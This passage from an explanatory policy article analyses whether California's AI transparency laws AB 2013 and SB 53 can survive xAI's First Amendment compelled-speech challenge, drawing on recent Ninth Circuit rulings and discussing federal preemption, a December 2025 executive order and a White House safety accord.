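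The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It will decide only whether xAI should get temporary relief, not whether AB 2013 is constitutional. The district court has paused the rest of the case until that ruling, and companies still have to publish their summaries.

### Facts and opinions in SB 53

In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, lawyers and campaigners warn that a broad ruling for xAI could reach well beyond training data and endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They think xAI will probably lose, but that a win would be very damaging. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

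A ruling for California would not necessarily protect SB 53, because the training-data law requires developers to disclose facts, such as the number of tokens in a dataset, while SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic risk, which is partly a prediction.

The Ninth Circuit has already been suspicious of laws that make companies disclose opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged California's AB 587, which required platforms to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought that a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but that a company explaining whether and how it moderated the state's categories would be giving its opinion on intensely disputed political subjects. It held that the requirements to provide these explanations were probably unconstitutional.

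AB 2013 differs from AB 587 in two ways. Developers can describe their data in their own words, and reporting when they collected web pages does not require them to take a position on a political dispute. xAI has concentrated on two items in AB 2013, which require developers to explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that developers' reasons for cleaning data are not controversial. This is probably true of removing duplicates, but less so if a company removes material it considers hateful or politically biased.

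SB 53 is closer to AB 587. The state chooses the ten topics a safety framework must cover, and a company has to explain its approach to each. The topics are less politically charged than hate speech, though people disagree sharply about whether models could escape human control.

A decision from 9 November 2026 may matter more for SB 53. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws on climate disclosure. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains how the court divided them:

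- Reports of a company's direct emissions, and of emissions from the energy it buys, are factual commercial speech and probably constitutional.
- Reports of emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders are too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech, and are probably unconstitutional.
- Reports on the financial risks of climate change are also probably unconstitutional, because they require predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements.

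AB 2013 mostly resembles the first group, since a company decides what it trains on. xAI could compare the duty to name a dataset's owners to the second group, but the comparison is weak because those owners' data goes into the company's product.

SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk look worryingly similar to the third group. SB 53 and the climate-risk reporting law also apply to companies of a similar size. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the revenue threshold for the climate-risk reports as $500 million, which is also the threshold for SB 53's main duties.

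California could answer that a climate-risk report concerns a company's whole strategy, while a transparency report under SB 53 concerns one model that customers are about to use. A bank that plans to give an AI agent access to its computers has a practical reason to ask whether the agent might break into other systems. This is a good argument for treating the assessment as product information, but the assessment is still a prediction.

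The free speech risk is greatest for the parts of SB 53 that require companies to publish judgements rather than facts. A model's release date, the languages it handles, the tests a company ran and the model's scores are all facts. So is the share of cyberattack requests that Astra refused. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra belongs at the Critical level is a judgement based on measurements. If courts blocked the requirement to publish judgements, a legislature could still ask for the tests, the results and the safeguards that were switched on at the time. Outsiders would then have to draw their own conclusions, which many could not do.

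Requirements to report to the state may also be less vulnerable to legal challenge than requirements to report to the public. Bernal distinguished between the two when he applied *Stolfi*, and SB 53 sends incident reports and assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Reporting to the state does not guarantee that a law will survive, though, because the reports in *X Corp.* also went to the attorney general, who was supposed to publish them.

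Some of the strongest safety obligations barely raise the question of compelled speech because they regulate conduct. These include requirements to protect a model's weights, test the model or stop punishing employees who report dangers. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would also have regulated conduct, although a developer who wanted to publish its weights might have argued that publication is speech. California chose disclosure partly because it was a lighter burden on companies, but a stricter law that regulates conduct could be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge.

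These predictions depend on decisions that may not last. The *Sanchez* panel split two to one, and Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked even the reports of direct emissions. He did not think that information about a company becomes commercial speech merely because investors find it useful. The case could go to a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or to the Supreme Court. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, so federal courts there do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

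### What Washington can do

Even if a state law satisfies the First Amendment, a valid federal law overrides it under the Constitution if the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states require more, or it can bar them from going further, as companies that complain about state laws usually want.

President Donald Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order in December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify state laws that the administration considered onerous, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI's lawsuit raises the same First Amendment question. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider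 a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or find an agency that Congress has authorized to override it. One argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unlawfully burden trade between states. Business groups made the same argument against California's climate laws. It is difficult to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers were outside California. Like the pork rules, AB 2013 and SB 53 treat Californian and outside companies the same.

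Congress has the clearest power to override state laws, but it has been reluctant to do so without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow 50 different laws for a model it releases everywhere at once. The differences in counting training compute that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan are one example. Small differences also cost money, such as when two states define an incident differently or set different deadlines for reporting one.

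The states can reply that their safety laws are similar, since New York and Illinois largely followed California, and that a company can meet the shortest deadline where they differ. Differences between state laws would be a much greater problem if one state required what another prohibited, such as publishing a test result.

The argument is stronger against broad laws on how businesses use AI, which can affect thousands of companies and differ more from state to state. xAI has also challenged one of these laws, suing Colorado's attorney general over the Colorado AI Act in April (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

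Inconsistency among state laws is also a reason to pass a good national law rather than have no law. If Congress blocked the state laws before writing its own, developers could spend several years under neither.

### Federal disclosure and the White House accord

Members of Congress have proposed national versions of both kinds of rule. The Senate's TRAIN Act, introduced in July 2025, aims to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted work, according to PPC Land. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records, which would help the novelist more than AB 2013 does. On safety, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them.

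A national law could replace the differing state laws, but it would not end the constitutional dispute, because the First and Fifth Amendments bind Congress as well as the states. If the courts accepted xAI's broadest argument about compelled speech, a federal requirement to summarize training data would be as vulnerable as California's. Companies that want a single federal standard to replace state disclosure laws therefore have reason to want xAI to win on narrow grounds or lose. TRAIN's subpoenas might survive a challenge more easily than a public summary requirement, since the developer would give its records to one person with a possible legal claim instead of addressing the public.

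On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as companies agreeing to "self-police". Because the accord is voluntary, it does not override SB 53 or AB 2013, no court can fine a company for leaving it, and it avoids the problem of compelled speech.
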